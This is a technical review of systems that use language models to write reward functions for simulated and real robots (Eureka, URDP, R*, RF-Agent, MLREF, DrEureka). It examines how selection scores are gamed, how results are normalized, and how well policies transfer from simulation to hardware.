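Scoring a policy by its best checkpoint reports its peak performance, even if the policy later gets worse. In one published log for a task of throwing an object from hand to hand, the policy trained on the human reward peaked at a success rate of 0.33 and had fallen to 0.03 by the last snapshot. The paper lists the human reward's success rate as 0.33. Every method was scored this way, and an engineer could reasonably save and use the best checkpoint, but the figures don't show how well the policies performed at the end of training.

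The main results also use the best of Eureka's five searches per task, while the human reward is a single program. This selection slightly inflates the reported figure by chance if Ma and colleagues chose the best search after the fresh runs, but not if they chose it before.

Rerunning training with new seeds doesn't correct a flaw in F. In the drawer task, F measures only whether the drawer is more than 0.39 open, so a reward that makes the arm yank it open will get full marks under every seed. The same limit applies to the sliding robot in the toy example. Eureka could write the missing penalty for contact between the legs, but if F is distance, sliding scores 9 and walking scores 8, so the search would discard any program that restored walking.

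### Rewards that look nothing like the human ones

GPT-4 might have been repeating reward code that it had seen in its training data. To check, Ma and colleagues collected every step of a policy's training, computed the Eureka and human rewards at each one, and measured their correlation. The correlation was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, even though the Eureka reward scored much higher on F.

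Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka finds new principles of reward design, some of which run against human intuition. They argue that human rewards are furthest from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better rewards. But a low correlation could also mean that the search dropped things people cared about. Human rewards often include goals that F leaves out, such as gentle or efficient movement, and a search scored only on F is not rewarded for keeping them. Both explanations predict a high F with a low correlation, so the correlation can't be used to distinguish between them.

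The two negatively correlated programs that Ma and colleagues print are more informative. One is the drawer reward that scored 11.98. It sums two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle and one for opening the drawer. The drawer term, exp(20 × opening), is worth about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success, while the gripper terms are worth at most 1 each. The reward has no penalty on force or jerky motion. It seems to have been written to satisfy F, and it does so very effectively.

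The other program scored 1.45 on the task of turning an object in the hand, and its code seems to work partly by accident. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The program multiplies the object's numbers by the target's and adds up the products. A sum of 1 or −1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the object is half a turn away. The rotation term then takes these values:

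| Sum of products | How far the object is from the target | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | perfect match | 1.65 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 1 | perfect match | 1.00 |

One kind of perfect match earns the highest reward, while the other earns no more than an object half a turn off. A comment in the code wrongly gives the sum's range as 0 to 1. The program has a bug, but PPO could still train with it, and Eureka kept the program because it scored well. It is hard to see a new design principle or an exploit here.

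### The humanoid that ran slower

The best evidence of a gap between F and what people want comes from Ma and colleagues' own experiment. They repeated the humanoid search with a person in place of the automatic summary. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one program instead of 16, the person watched the trained policy and described in a sentence or two what was wrong, and GPT-4 revised the reward.

Ma and colleagues published the whole exchange. The first policy moved by squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The next one alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The person asked for upright running, and the humanoid then hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next program tried to discourage hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. The person had read the code before making this last request, although the paper describes the feedback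 as requiring no expertise.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order. One showed this humanoid, whose reward was developed with five programs and four short human comments. The other showed the humanoid trained with the best reward that Eureka had found using F, in a search over as many as 400 programs. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

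The study is small, with one video per policy, and the viewers judged how the running looked. They could not see joint torques or how often the humanoid fell. Whether the original result counts as search-level gaming depends on what the designer wanted. The task description asked for a humanoid that runs "as fast as possible", and F measured that, so the faster policy did what was asked. If the designer wanted a runner that people would trust near them, selecting by F gave the wrong policy, and more rounds or seeds would not have fixed that.

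Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a score people can define, and that some behavior, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to score. In simulation, an ugly or violent gait has no consequences. In their only hardware test, which was preliminary, a real robot hopped. A policy trained with a Eureka reward later failed on a real quadruped. For behavior that is hard to score, they suggest that a model able to interpret video could watch the policies and write the comments.

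## After Eureka: language models choose the terms, numerical search sets the weights

In Eureka, the language model writes the reward terms and picks their weights in the same step. It is good at naming relevant terms, such as the distance from a gripper to a drawer handle. It has much less information for choosing between a weight of 0.3 and one of 0.8, and each bad guess wastes a full training run. Several later systems therefore treat the form of the reward and its numbers as separate problems.

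Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, report that performance dropped during Eureka's search in 23% of Isaac Gym tasks. In 75% of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers, not the terms. On one task it kept switching among a few settings and never converged.

Some of these drops are probably due to luck, because the best of 16 single training runs tends to have an inflated score that the next round can't match. The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changed only the numbers in rounds that went well.

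The same team provided better evidence by comparing two versions of its system, each given the same number of training runs. A language model tuned the weights in one, and Bayesian optimization did in the other. The version with Bayesian optimization did better.

### Bayesian optimization for the weights

Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, asks a language model for a batch of rewards and measures how often each term recurs:

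U = 1 − (the share of sampled rewards that contain a nearly identical term)

In URDP, a term for forward speed that appears in 12 of 16 rewards has an uncertainty U of 0.25, and a term that appears in only one has a U of 0.94. Before any training, URDP discards rewards that have the same terms as others, then runs Bayesian optimization on the weights of the rest. Each trial is a training run that ends in a task score like Eureka's. Afterwards the language model revises the terms and the cycle repeats.

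The uncertainties also guide the Bayesian optimization. The standard rule that URDP starts from picks the weights with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. URDP multiplies that expected improvement by

exp(−(U₁(w₁ − w₁\*)² + U₂(w₂ − w₂\*)² + …))

where w₁\*, w₂\* and so on are the best weights found so far. Moving one weight by 1 multiplies the expected improvement by 0.78 if the term's U is 0.25, but by 0.39 if it is 0.94. The search therefore varies the weights of common terms more freely than those of rare ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the score changes little with the weight of an uncertain term, so exploring it would waste runs.

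The URDP paper describes giving uncertain rewards extra trials, but its pseudocode divides the number of trials by the uncertainty, which gives them fewer. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two.

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks, the 29 used to test Eureka and six from the manipulation benchmark ManiSkill2. With equal numbers of training runs, URDP's average success rate on the two-handed tasks was 67.5%, against 46.6% for Eureka and 45.9% for the human-written rewards. On ManiSkill2 it was 79.2%, against 44.9% for Eureka. URDP also needed fewer runs to reach its best reward, about 58 per two-handed task against Eureka's 80, and 32 against 99 on ManiSkill2. On the Isaac tasks, the paper claims a 132% improvement in the human-normalized score, but the scores it lists, 3.424 and 1.607, give 113%.

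*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pairing of a language model with Bayesian optimization. The method optimizes each reward term independently, which should take less compute but could miss weights that only work in combination.

### R\*: fitting the numbers to comparisons

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R\**, tune the numbers on a different signal. Their system keeps a population of rewards built from modules, each of which computes one term. To change a reward's structure, it either uses a language model to revise the reward or inserts a module from another reward. For example, it could add a good lifting term to a reward that already has a good grasping term. The survey *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that these module swaps need no call to a language model and produce a quarter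 of each batch. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) reimplements R\* for a comparison, with 12 language-model revisions and 4 module swaps per batch. This reimplementation revises the best reward found so far and favors high-ranking rewards as parents for the swaps.

To set the numbers, a language model writes several critics. These are programs that compare two short segments of robot motion and decide which is better. R\* then adjusts the reward's parameters until the reward agrees with the critics. The method is a standard one for learning from preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns total rewards into a probability:

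P(A is better than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward that segment A would earn under the current parameters. The fit searches for the parameters that make the critics' judgments most probable. It only recomputes rewards for recorded motion, so it can try thousands of settings without training a policy for each one.

The comparisons can only rule out bad behavior that some earlier policy has already shown, as the toy robot that can walk, lunge or stand illustrates. Its reward is distance minus w times energy, so walking earns 8 − 4w and standing earns 0. Suppose the recorded segments contain only walking and standing, and the critics prefer walking. The model gives that preference a probability of 0.982 at w = 1 and 0.9995 at w = 0.1, so the fit pushes w toward zero, where training would produce the lunge. If the recordings also include lunges and the critics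 rank walking above them, the best fit is about w = 0.89, and training produces walking.

The critics can also be wrong. According to the lay summary of R\*, the system uses only segments on which at least three of five critics agree. If critics must choose between two options, at least three always agree, so this rule filters out nothing unless they can also call a tie. Five independent critics that are each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority 94% of the time, but critics written by one language model are likely to make the same mistakes.

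Li and colleagues report that, on eight manipulation tasks from Isaac Gym and the two-handed benchmark, policies trained with R\*'s rewards learned faster and reached higher final success rates than those trained with Eureka's. Their abstract doesn't include the size of the improvement or the number of training runs, so readers can't tell from it whether the two methods used equal compute.

The slightly earlier *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) also corrects a language model's numbers from comparisons. The language model proposes a reward, and the system updates the reward's parameters when feedback from the robot's attempts shows that the reward ranks those attempts wrongly.

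### RF-Agent: a tree of reward programs

Eureka develops only the best program of each round, so it discards a mediocre program even if one edit would have made it good. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every program in a tree, where each program is a child of the one it was edited from. A language model makes five kinds of edits. One changes the form of the reward by adding or removing terms, and another changes only its parameters. In the other three, the model combines the parent with high-scoring programs from elsewhere in the tree, reasons over the sequence of edits that led to the parent, or tries to write a program structurally different from those already tried.

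RF-Agent separates changes to the reward terms from changes to their weights, but it has no numerical optimizer. To change the weights, the language model proposes new numbers based on the training statistics, as in Eureka, and each proposal still requires a training run.

The search chooses which program to edit with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Leaving out one part, a child's priority is

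(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ √(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child)

Q reflects the task scores of the program and its descendants, N is the number of visits, and λ decreases during the search. Suppose a parent has nine visits. One child has a scaled score of 0.9 and eight visits, and the other has a score of 0.4 and one visit. At λ = 0.5, their priorities are 1.28 and 1.47, so the search chooses the less-visited child. At λ = 0.1, they are 0.98 and 0.61, so it chooses the higher-scoring child.

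The part left out is the language model's guess at how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards for hard tasks often score near zero, so the search has nothing to compare. A program's Q moves toward the highest Q among its children, so one lucky training run raises the priority of the whole branch above it.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent, Eureka and an automatic version of REvolve, allowing each method 80 reward programs per task on seven Isaac Gym tasks and 512 per task on ten two-handed tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent's average normalized score on the Isaac tasks was 1.70 and Eureka's was 0.63. With the larger GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00, so Eureka with the larger model scored higher than RF-Agent with the smaller one. On three of the two-handed tasks, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the success rate of the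 human-written reward, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of that rate.

### MLREF: a pool of reusable terms

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward terms instead of whole programs, storing each term as a module with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. In every round, a language model adds, deletes, modifies or rewrites modules in three copies of the pool, and the system trains one policy from each copy. It discards any copy that scores more than a set margin below the best so far, then merges the rest, keeping the best-scoring version of each module. If it discards all three, it returns to the previous pool.

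Half of a module's weight comes from the language model, and half comes from the correlation between the module's reward and the task score during training. Because a reward may take time to affect performance, the system computes this correlation at several delays and uses the highest.

Suppose a runner's reward has three modules that the language model considers equally important. Their correlations with speed are 0.9 for a speed module, 0 for an upright-posture module that barely changes, and −0.6 for an effort module that worsens as the robot runs faster. Under the published settings, ignoring the smoothing between rounds, their weights are about 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17. The speed module gets almost four times the weight of either safeguard because of its higher correlation, but correlation can't show that a module caused the improvement. The posture module might be the reason the robot stays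 up long enough to run.

Liu and colleagues ran each MLREF search three times, with nine rounds of three training runs each time, and kept the best result. This took 81 training runs, compared with 80 each for Eureka and RF-Agent. All three systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MLREF had the highest average on both groups of tasks, by 25.2% on the seven Isaac tasks and 6.6% on the ten two-handed ones.

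When the team removed the correlation and let the language model set the weights alone, performance on three tasks fell to an average of 64% of the full system's. Most of the loss came from stacking blocks, where the success rate dropped from 0.31 to 0.04, but the full system's own results on that task varied by 0.24 between seeds. Versions with a component removed also tended to select rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test. Liu and colleagues call this overfitting, and a search that rewards lucky runs would produce the same pattern.

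### Spending less on each candidate

Other systems leave the weights to the language model and try to spend less compute on each training run. Gao and colleagues cite ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization), a 2024 system by Zhang, Hong and colleagues that selects among rewards while policies are still training, so that promising rewards get more of the training budget. In a simple version of this idea, 16 rewards would each get a tenth of a full run and the best four would then finish, which takes the compute of 5.2 full runs instead of 16. Like Hyperband, this approach risks dropping rewards that peak late.

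The *Bird's-Eye View* survey describes two systems that reuse trained networks. ROSKA starts each new candidate from a blend of the previous best policy and a random network, and uses Bayesian optimization over short training runs to choose the proportions. LaRes gives each reward in a population its own learning agent. From time to time, a language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one, and their agents restart from the best agent. LaRes is close to population-based training, with a language model in place of random changes, and here too training on the last reward alone may not reproduce the policy.

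### How far ahead of Eureka these systems are

| System | What sets the weights | Training runs per task | Same number for Eureka? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URDP | Bayesian optimization on the task score | about 32 to 58 on average to reach its best reward | yes, when comparing quality |
| R\* | fit to the critics' comparisons | not given in the abstract | not given in the abstract |
| RF-Agent | language model | 80 or 512 | yes |
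| MLREF | language model and correlation with the task score | 81 | yes, 80 |

The averages for RF-Agent and MLREF depend heavily on one task. Both teams use the human-normalized score for the Isaac tasks. On the drawer task the sparse and human baselines have success rates of 0.04 and 0.11, so every 0.07 of success adds a full point. MLREF's success rate of 0.997 becomes a normalized score of 13.7. Neither team capped such scores at 3, as Ma and colleagues had done. Recomputing the averages from the published task scores without the drawer gives a different picture:

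| Study | System | Average, all seven Isaac tasks | Average without the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Eureka leads on the other six tasks. Across all 17 tasks, Eureka has the best mean on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's reward opened the drawer nearly every time, compared with about 40% of the time for Eureka's, but the claim that MLREF designs better rewards in general has weak support.

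The evidence is strongest for URDP, because its lead also appears in plain success rates, which normalization can't inflate. All of these results come from the teams that built the systems. The comparisons also gave Eureka 80 programs per task, a fifth of the 400 that Ma and colleagues used, so they show which search does best with few runs. With 400, Eureka might close some of the gap.

### A better search on the same score

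URDP, RF-Agent and MLREF all rank candidates by a task score that somebody else wrote. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes the same limitation in Eureka, which can refine a reward but can't define good performance.

The scores that Gao and colleagues list for the two-handed tasks have obvious gaps. In the kettle task, the robot must pour water into a bucket, but the score only measures whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. In the bottle task, the hands must open a cap without letting it fall, but the score measures whether a distance, evidently between the cap and the bottle, is greater than 0.03, so a cap that lands on the floor would pass. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RF-Agent scored a perfect 1.000 on the kettle and all three systems scored about 0.99 on the bottle. These numbers don't show whether any water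 reached the bucket or where the caps ended up.

Choosing the terms separately from the weights probably makes this problem worse when a numerical optimizer tunes the weights on the task score alone. A language model's guess at a weight draws on some idea of sensible robot behavior. In the toy example, it might guess an energy weight that produces walking, while Bayesian optimization scored on distance would find the lunge. The language model's weakness with numbers may have accidentally protected against this a little.

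This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result, and it applies to the systems in different degrees. URDP is the most exposed, because the task score alone determines the weights. In RF-Agent the language model still chooses them, although it is prompted to raise the task score. MLREF keeps half of the language model's judgment, but its correlations favor whatever moves with the score. Its rollback can also block repairs, because the system restores the old pool if removing a loophole lowers the score by more than the margin. MLREF also prompts the language model not to assume that behavior must be smooth or stable, because success may come from "aggressive, unstable, or surprising interactions". That advice is reasonable for maximizing a benchmark score but worrying for a policy meant to run on a robot.

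R\* could be less vulnerable to rewards that exploit the task score, because its critics can flag problems that the score ignores, such as a dropped cap. But the language model has to identify those problems, and a candidate that exploits the score can still win if the system picks its final reward by task score.

If a loophole gives the highest score available, a search that needs half as many runs to find high scores will probably also find the loophole in fewer runs. A small experiment could test this by giving Eureka and URDP a score with a known gap, such as distance without a penalty for falling, and counting how many training runs each one needs before its top-ranked policy exploits the gap.

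## DrEureka: from simulator score to real robots

Eureka, URDP, RF-Agent and MLREF evaluate their candidates and report their final results in simulation, so a reward that exploits the simulator looks good at both stages. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), like Eureka, had GPT-4 write rewards in simulation, but then ran the trained policies on two real robots: the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, and the LEAP hand, which has three fingers and a thumb.

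The system works in three stages:

1. GPT-4 searches for a reward with Eureka's loop, but the prompt now includes a safety instruction.
2. The policy trained with the winning reward runs in simulators with altered physics, which shows how much friction, extra mass and so on it can tolerate.
3. GPT-4 proposes 16 sets of ranges for these physical values, within the tolerated limits. PPO trains a new policy for each set, using the same reward and varying the physics at random within the ranges.

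### What the simulator score left out

The Go1's main task was to walk forward at 2 meters per second on flat ground. The selection score F adds up, over the time steps of an episode,

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the forward speed. F is high for any motion that keeps the robot's body moving at about 2 meters per second, however it does so.

Ma and colleagues argue that a robot can often raise its simulator score by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so rewards with safety terms, such as a penalty on torque, tend to score lower than rewards without them.

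DrEureka also ran the reward search with a plain task description, which is ordinary Eureka. GPT-4's winning reward had a term for speed and small penalties for changes in the action and for the body's rotation. In simulation, the trained robot reached 1.83 meters per second while dragging three feet and its hip on the ground. The real Go1 fell on its face at the starting line, so its reported speed is 0.00.

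The reward still included a safety term, a penalty for jerky commands, but this penalty doesn't prevent a robot from dragging its hip, because that motion can be smooth.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later found the same pattern in simulation. Of 67 policies trained on generated rewards for walking and crawling humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but two of the study's authors rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The naturalness ratings are limited evidence because they come from only two people, both of whom helped design the study, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgment.

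### A safety instruction in the prompt

Ma and colleagues argue against adding safety terms by hand after the search, because an engineer would have to define the terms without knowing how they would interact with the rest of the reward. A safety term that is too large can make the robot overly cautious, like the toy robot that stands still when the energy weight is 3.

They put the requirements into the prompt instead. For the Go1, the instruction asks for a policy that is steady and stable, with minimal changes in the action. The torso should stay near a height of 0.34 meters and upright, and the legs should move smoothly and avoid the joint limits. GPT-4 turned this into a product of five factors, which simplifies to

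reward = exp(−(|v − 2| + 5 |z − 0.34| + 5 × tilt + 0.1 × change in action))

and to zero whenever a joint is past its limit. Here z is the height of the torso. The constants 1, 5, 5 and 0.1 do the job of weights, but inside an exponent, so the terms multiply instead of adding. A very low torso shrinks the whole reward, and speed can't make up for that as easily as it could in a sum.

Take two policies that differ only in speed and height. One runs at 1.83 meters per second with its torso at 0.20 meters, an invented height for the dragging gait. The other runs at 1.70 with its torso at 0.34. Each step then earns:

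| | Dragging, 1.83 m/s | Upright, 1.70 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score F | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Speed term in plain Eureka's reward | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| DrEureka's reward | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Only DrEureka's reward is higher for the upright robot. Training with PPO on this reward therefore encourages the policy to keep the robot's body up, although F does not reward doing so.

The instruction changes the programs GPT-4 writes, but the outer loop still ranks them by F. If 15 of 16 programs produced the upright run and one produced the dragging run, the search would pick the dragging one. The instruction seems to have made such programs rare or absent, and the search selected a reward whose policy, trained without randomized physics, ran at 1.70 meters per second in simulation and walked at 1.21 on the real Go1. A search over many more programs would be more likely to find one that follows the instruction's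 wording but not its intent, and nobody has measured how well the instruction works at that scale.

Ma and colleagues overstate DrEureka's autonomy when they write that it generates its designs "without human supervision". The five factors of the reward match the requirements in the prompt almost one for one. People chose the reward terms and the target height, leaving GPT-4 to choose the formulas and constants.

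GPT-4's formulas did have one clear advantage, which is that the robot learned faster with them than with the human-written reward. The human reward measures speed with the same narrow curve as F. With a target of 2 meters per second, a robot standing still earns about one ten-millionth of the maximum for that term, so small improvements in speed barely change its reward. In simulation, the robot made little progress with the human reward unless a curriculum gradually raised the target speed. Under DrEureka's reward, a robot that stands upright and still earns 0.135, and any extra speed adds to that. The robot needed no curriculum with this reward.

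### Which physics the first policy tolerates

A simulator only approximates a real robot, and a policy trained under one exact friction value may fail on a floor with another. Domain randomization trains the policy across many versions of the physics. The engineer has to choose which quantities to vary and by how much. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy depends on the simulator's exact values. If they are too wide, the policy must handle conditions that no real robot meets, and training may fail.

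DrEureka sets the outer limits with a procedure that Ma and colleagues call a reward-aware physics prior. It takes the policy from the first stage and one physical quantity at a time. It sets that quantity to a series of test values, leaves everything else at the default and runs the policy without further training. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits. GPT-4 then reads the limits for all 13 quantities and proposes narrower ranges, with a short explanation of each. One of its proposals for the Go1 included these:

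| Quantity | Values tested | Tolerated by the first policy | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in center of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

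The test takes little compute because it involves no training, but it varies one quantity at a time, so it can't detect failures that occur only in combination, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor. It also takes the lowest and highest successful values as limits, which assumes that every value between them works. These limits describe what the first policy can handle in simulation, and the real robot's values need not fall within them.

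An alternative is to measure the robot. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization on a simulated pendulum whose true mass and length were hidden from the learner. With no measurements, the policy scored about −771, where scores closer to zero are better. Ten short measurement runs raised this to −344. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749. Once any measurements were available, widening the range around the estimate made the score worse.

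This was an easy case for measurement because the pendulum had only two unknowns and the training simulator used the right equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when the simulator leaves something out, such as slack in the gears or delays. Still, their result fits DrEureka's finding that very wide ranges hurt, and it suggests that a few measurements on the Go1 might have helped. DrEureka did use one measurement for the robot hand, the real cube's mass of 0.046 kilograms, which was included in the prompt. GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kilograms, although the first policy's limits ran from 0.01 to 1.

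### Results on the real Go1

Ma and colleagues measured speed and distance on a 5-meter track in the lab. Apart from the first two rows, every policy in the table trained with DrEureka's reward:

| Reward and randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward, human-chosen ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
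| Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The full tolerated ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within the tolerated limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges, with no limits in the prompt | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's ranges within the tolerated limits, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| The best of those 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

The gap between plain Eureka's 0.00 and DrEureka's 1.83 combines two changes, because plain Eureka had neither the safety instruction nor randomized physics. Without randomization, adding the instruction raised the result from 0.00 to 1.21. The reward alone took the robot from falling over to walking almost as fast as it did with the human design. GPT-4's randomization ranges added another 0.45 on average. However, the paper prints only one winning reward for each condition, and another search without the instruction might have found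 a better gait. Randomization might also have discouraged some of the dragging, but the team didn't train plain Eureka's reward with it.

With human-chosen randomization ranges, DrEureka's reward and the human-written reward performed about equally on the real robot, reaching 1.35 and 1.32. DrEureka's real-world advantage over the human design appears only when GPT-4 also chooses the ranges. The team never trained the human-written reward with GPT-4's ranges, so it is unclear whether those ranges suit DrEureka's reward in particular or would have improved the human-written one as much.

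The human baseline was also trained on a harder task. It had to follow a range of commanded speeds, while DrEureka's policies were trained only for the test speed of 2 meters per second.

Without the tolerated limits, GPT-4's ranges were dangerous. Fifteen of the 16 policies moved jerkily, often tripping the motors' power protection, and the team scored those as zero. The averages imply that the remaining policy walked at about 1.4 meters per second and finished the track. Fifteen policies also failed when GPT-4 was given only the very wide ranges that the procedure had tested. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the published human ranges, since it could have used them here. That is reasonable for the ranges, but its training data may still have included walking rewards.

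Even training on the full tolerated ranges had a drawback, which Ma and colleagues attribute mainly to friction, where the limits were widest. Their torque readings from the real robot show that policies trained on the full ranges pushed harder with the hips than those trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges.

### Tuning the ranges on the robot itself

Two of the baselines used numerical search over the randomization ranges but did not change the reward, so their results don't show whether Bayesian optimization or GPT-4 is better at setting reward weights.

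The first was the cross-entropy method, a simpler relative of the CMA-ES search in AutoRL's navigation study. The second was BayRn, which uses the same kind of Gaussian-process search as AutoRL's later study. Both scored a set of ranges by training a policy with it and running that policy on the real Go1. Each method tried 16 sets in total, the same number as DrEureka.

Starting from the tolerated limits, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 meters per second and BayRn reached 1.28. Without those limits, the cross-entropy method scored zero. DrEureka's average policy beat all of them. DrEureka took 3 hours, compared with 10 for the cross-entropy method and 20 for BayRn, because its 16 policies can train at the same time.

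The baselines had the advantage of learning from real trials during the search. But they had to choose 26 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each of 13 quantities, and 16 trials are very few for a numerical search of that size. GPT-4's training gives it some prior information that gravity hardly changes and that floors differ in friction. With hundreds of trials the numerical methods might match its results, though few teams would run hundreds of untested policies on a real robot.

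### The headline percentages

The paper's introduction reports that DrEureka is 34% faster than the human design and travels 20% farther. In the table, the best policy is 39% faster (1.83 against 1.32) and the average one is 26% faster. The best policy's distance does match the 20% figure (5.00 against 4.17). The 34% may be an average over several surfaces, since the introduction refers to "various real-world evaluation terrains" and the team also tested the best policy on artificial grass, on a sidewalk and with socks on the robot's feet. The paper shows those results only as a chart, where DrEureka matches or beats the human design in each test.

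The 26% figure is fairer because the best policy was chosen from 16 using the real trials, so its score includes some luck. It leads the average by 0.17, less than the standard deviation of 0.25 across the 16. The human design was not selected this way. The human design's speed varied by 0.44, so even a gap of 0.34 is uncertain. Distance is a weak measure here because the track was only 5 meters long, which limited how far any robot could travel.

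### Turning a cube in the hand

In the second test, the LEAP hand had to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds without dropping it. The policy received only the 16 joint angles and their history, not the cube's position.

| | Rotation (radians) | Time until the cube fell (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 |

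The best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, and the human design turned it 3.24 radians, about half a turn. The introduction reports this as "nearly 300% more", but it is 2.9 times as far, or 190% more. The results section correctly gives it as nearly three times the rotation. The human design held the cube for the full 20 seconds, while the average policy turned it 44% further but dropped it sooner.

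The two rewards also encouraged slightly different behavior. The human-written reward gives no extra credit for spinning faster than 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, so it doesn't encourage a policy to reach 9.39 radians. GPT-4's reward keeps increasing above 0.25 radians per second, although more slowly. The cap in the human-written reward can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on it did not reach 5 radians either.

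Ma and colleagues added the same cap to the selection score by hand because the simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds that were not real. Without the cap, a reward that provoked those errors could have scored highest in the search. Ma and colleagues comment that the policy gets no explicit reward for going faster than the cap. This is true of the score, but GPT-4's reward function does give reward for speeds above the cap.

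### A robot on a yoga ball

In the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on a 34-inch yoga ball, a task with no existing reward. Isaac Gym could not model a soft ball, so the simulated one was rigid. The prompt included a description of this difference and an instruction for GPT-4 to allow for it when choosing the ranges. GPT-4's choices included a wide range for the ball's bounciness.

In DrEureka, a person set a reward weight through an unusually specific prompt. The prompt included an instruction to keep the penalties small and gave a scale for torque, 0.00001, because the simulated torques came from a neural network and GPT-4 could not have guessed their size.

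In one published exchange, a revision raised the average selection score, roughly the number of time steps on the ball, from 115 to 407. GPT-4 made the penalty on jerky actions five times larger, doubled the bonus for standing high enough, and put that bonus into an exponential to make "the reward gradient [...] smoother". But the exponential grows by only 1% for every 10 centimeters of height, so the bonus was still practically on or off. The improvement must have come from one of the other changes or from a lucky run.

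In the lab the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the pushes and varied physics in the simulator, which made balancing harder. The lab robot also wore a loose strap, which a person held level with its body to catch it if it fell. At that angle the strap couldn't hold the robot up, but it could stop it from tipping sideways if pulled taut. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot kept going for more than four minutes over grass, sidewalks and wooden bridges, and it recovered when people kicked the ball or deflated it.

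These tests show that the policy transfers to conditions the simulator left out. They included no human-designed policy or second reward for comparison, so they can't show how much of the transfer is due to GPT-4's choices. The team's project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), also has videos of the robot falling off the ball.

### Sixteen policies and no way to rank them

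DrEureka ends with 16 policies and no method for choosing among them, which the paper lists as a limitation. Each policy trains under its own physics ranges, so a policy with easy physics will score higher in simulation than one with hard physics, regardless of which is better. Comparing returns under different reward weights has the same problem. Ma and colleagues therefore ran all 16 on the robot and reported the best and the average.

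An engineer who follows this procedure gets the best figures only after running 16 untried policies on real hardware. Picking one at random gives the average figures in expectation. The difference is small on the Go1, but the best cube policy turned the cube twice as far as the average one.

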